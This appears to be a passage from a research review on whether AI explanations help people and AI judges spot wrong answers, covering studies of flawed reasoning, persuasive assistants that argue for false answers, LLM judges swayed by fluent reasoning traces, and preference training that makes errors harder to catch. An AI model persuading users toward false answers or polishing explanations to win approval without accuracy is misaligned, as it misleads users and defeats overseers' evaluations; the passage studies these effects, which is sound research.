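Two-sided explanations gave the lowest false trust and the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. Every kind of explanation lowered false trust in Palod and colleagues' results, although they conclude that traces and one-sided explanations increased it. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by about 14. The ranking of the conditions is uncertain because each had only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Even the 7-point gap between two-sided explanations and no explanation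 could be due to chance.

The benefit depended on what readers already knew. Among people who thought they could solve a problem given more time, false trust was 35.7% with two-sided explanations and 51.0% with the answer alone. Among people who had no idea how to solve it, false trust was slightly lower with full traces (43.9%) than with two-sided explanations (45.9%). People who said they immediately knew the answer judged best with no explanation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, likewise found that explanations did not help 19 undergraduates who could do the mathematics problems themselves. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them.

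Participants in the exam study also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. One-sided explanations were rated favourably most often (83.0% of responses), although a different model had written them afterwards. The actual traces were rated favourably least often (56.5%). People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). People may call a trace helpful because they already believe the answer, so these ratings don't show whether the trace persuaded them.

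### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied the quality of the reasoning. They showed 800 people one case each, in which an AI model judged whether the behaviour in a picture and its caption was morally acceptable. The researchers altered sound reasoning by leaving out a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also made the wording hedged ("might"), neutral or confident ("definitely"). Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system, each from 1 to 7.

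| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People trusted reasoning about a point less when it contained contradictions or invented content. Missing steps were much harder for them to notice, perhaps because some seemed too obvious to state. Six AI models also had more trouble with missing steps, catching 30% to 68% of them compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. Both people and AI judges may therefore fail to notice when an explanation misleads by leaving out evidence.

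Confident wording reduced error reports to 40.5%, from 50.4% with hedged wording, but hardly changed trust. These averages evidently include sound reasoning, because the three flawed kinds alone average 58%. Some of the drop may therefore be fewer false alarms, although Park and colleagues found the largest effect on reasoning with missing steps.

Participants who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12, almost as high as the 3.23 from those who had read sound reasoning. Those who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99. The researchers didn't assign people to notice errors, so the causation could run either way. For example, someone who already agrees with a verdict may check the argument less carefully.

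### Assistants that are consistently wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who use the same assistant repeatedly learn to discount its arguments. The four experiments had 123, 128, 420 and 386 participants. People answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

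The table shows how often participants adopted the assistant's answer in that fifth conversation. With feedback, participants learned the true answer after every conversation.

| Fifth question | Assistant's earlier record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Participant was unsure | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Participant was unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
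| Participant was confident and correct | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Participant was confident and correct | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The first three rows combine two experiments in which the assistant's final argument was true for about half of the participants. The last two rows are better evidence about false arguments, because they come from one experiment where feedback was assigned at random and the final argument was always false. Participants were on average 95% confident in their correct answer, but without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% of them to abandon it. Feedback cut this to 21%. With about 50 people in that group, 21% was not reliably above the roughly 3% that Jones and colleagues expected by chance. The 61% for unsure participants was clearly above its chance level of about 40%.

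Without feedback, the assistant's track record made no detectable difference to people's final decisions. Even with feedback, people relied on assistants they distrusted. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still adopted its last answer.

Much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. In the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 42% of participants in conversation, compared with 17% when it stated an answer without arguing for it. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 changed people's minds in 83% of first conversations where it disagreed with them, while human advisors did so in 50%.

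True arguments had an advantage over false ones mainly when people were already confident. Combining the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that AI advisors were about 17 points more successful with true arguments when the participant was 90% confident, but only about 1 point more successful at 50% confidence. People usually ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when false arguments worked almost as well as true ones.

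Some features of the experiments may exaggerate the effect. The assistants were trying to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant that makes a mistake, and participants earned nothing for accuracy. The researchers measured beliefs immediately after each conversation, and the changes may not have lasted.

### AI judges that read another model's reasoning

Developers often use AI judges in place of human readers. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked ten models to judge answers with and without the answering model's reasoning. The judges did not reason before giving their verdicts, although reasoning improved small judges in the tests by Jayarao and colleagues.

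In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. The published error rates are shares of all answers, so the table converts them into shares of the wrong answers or of the right answers. Each cell gives the rate without the reasoning, then with it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 66% → 75% |
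| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 53% → 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 62% → 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 51% → 31% |

Reading the reasoning made the weak judge accept nearly every answer. In one case, Qwen3-8B confidently named the wrong woman as the girl in a Green Day music video, and its explanation was coherent enough to persuade weak judges.

The results only partly support Tu and colleagues' conclusion that stronger judges can use reasoning as evidence. After reading the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught far more wrong answers, but it also rejected 44% of the right ones. Its accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, fell from 81% to 74%, while DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 73% to 76%. Much of the apparent improvement came from greater strictness, which raises accuracy when most answers are wrong. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning,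 every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after reading the reasoning.

High accuracy on an easy test can hide a judge's failure to reject wrong answers. On school mathematics, where 94% of the answers were right, the Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning. But it accepted 99% of the answers, and accepting all of them would have given 94% accuracy.

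To separate fluency from factual accuracy, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements of common knowledge into the reasoning, such as the length of Earth's orbit. These interrupted the argument without adding errors. The researchers then made the same statements false, for example by shortening the orbit from 365 days to 100. The table shows the share of answers that judges accepted when the statements came at the beginning. In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were right.

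| Judge | Original reasoning | True statements inserted | False statements inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Interrupting the argument lowered acceptance for every judge, and by 30 points for both Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o, although the answers were the same. Making the statements false had a smaller and less consistent effect, lowering Qwen3-8B's acceptance by another 13 points but slightly raising GPT-4o's. The judges therefore responded strongly to how smoothly the text read. The experiment is weaker evidence of how they respond to factual accuracy, because none of the false statements was relevant to the answer. A harder test would put the error in a claim that the answer depends on.

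### When approval is the measure

Developers train and evaluate many models based on approval from people or AI judges, so more convincing explanations can raise a model's score without improving its decisions. The Qwen3-8B judge accepted 57.8% of the factual answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. In both cases 23.2% of the answers were correct, so an evaluation that relied on this judge would show a gain of about 30 percentage points with no improvement in accuracy.

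Human approval can mislead in the same way. In the exam study, people accepted more answers with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones (66.0% vs. 57.3%) and more often found the one-sided explanations helpful (83.0% vs. 72.4%). A developer who chose by either measure would pick one-sided explanations, although readers judged the answers slightly more accurately with two-sided ones.

There is some evidence that preference training has this effect. Zhu and colleagues had three AI raters judge answers first without and then with the model's explanation. When Tulu 3.1 8B had been trained only on example responses, its explanations of school mathematics problems helped the raters catch 71.7% of the wrong answers they had at first accepted. After the model was trained on preferences between responses, the raters caught 60.2%. More accurate models also tended to make errors that were harder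 to spot.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that polished writing removes signs of error. But a better model makes mistakes on harder problems, and those mistakes might be difficult to spot however it wrote. Comparing explanations of the same wrong answers would help separate these causes.

People also don't reliably prefer the format that best helps them find mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with errors inserted into some of it. With plain step-by-step text, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported errors in 7.7% of sound cases. With text that stated a plan before carrying it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Yet 13 people preferred the planned format overall, and 11 preferred the plain one. Each format had at most 50 of these judgments, so the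 exact rates are uncertain. There is a similar mismatch in training text, where the rationales that produced the best models were the hardest to read.

### Claims that readers can check

Explanations are more useful when readers can compare them with something else. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI verdict and two source documents they could click to open. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so false trust, the share of used verdicts that were wrong, was about 33%.

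Adding a written explanation did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts. The rate was 35.5% without an explanation, 39.5% with reasons for the verdict and 32.1% with reasons for the AI's uncertainty. But explanations reduced checking. Only 55% to 57% of participants who saw one opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Everyone had access to the documents, so the study can't show how much they improved decisions. Nearly everyone used them, though, whereas in earlier studies that offered only links to outside sources, people followed the links 10% to 28% of the time.

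Zhu and colleagues tested more directly whether outside information makes explanations more useful. They measured how accurately AI raters judged answers, giving equal weight to right and wrong answers and to easy and hard cases. Chance on this measure is 0.5. Rewriting explanations in a more structured, professional or simple style lowered the score for all three models on school mathematics. Comparing each solution with several alternatives and pointing out the disagreements raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 on two sets of mathematics problems.

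That method didn't work reliably on factual questions, where the rewriting model couldn't use the alternatives to verify individual claims. Having Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each claim and mark the doubtful ones raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. But Sonnet 4.5 was much stronger than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models whose explanations it checked, and a developer working with the strongest models may not have a stronger one to use as a checker.
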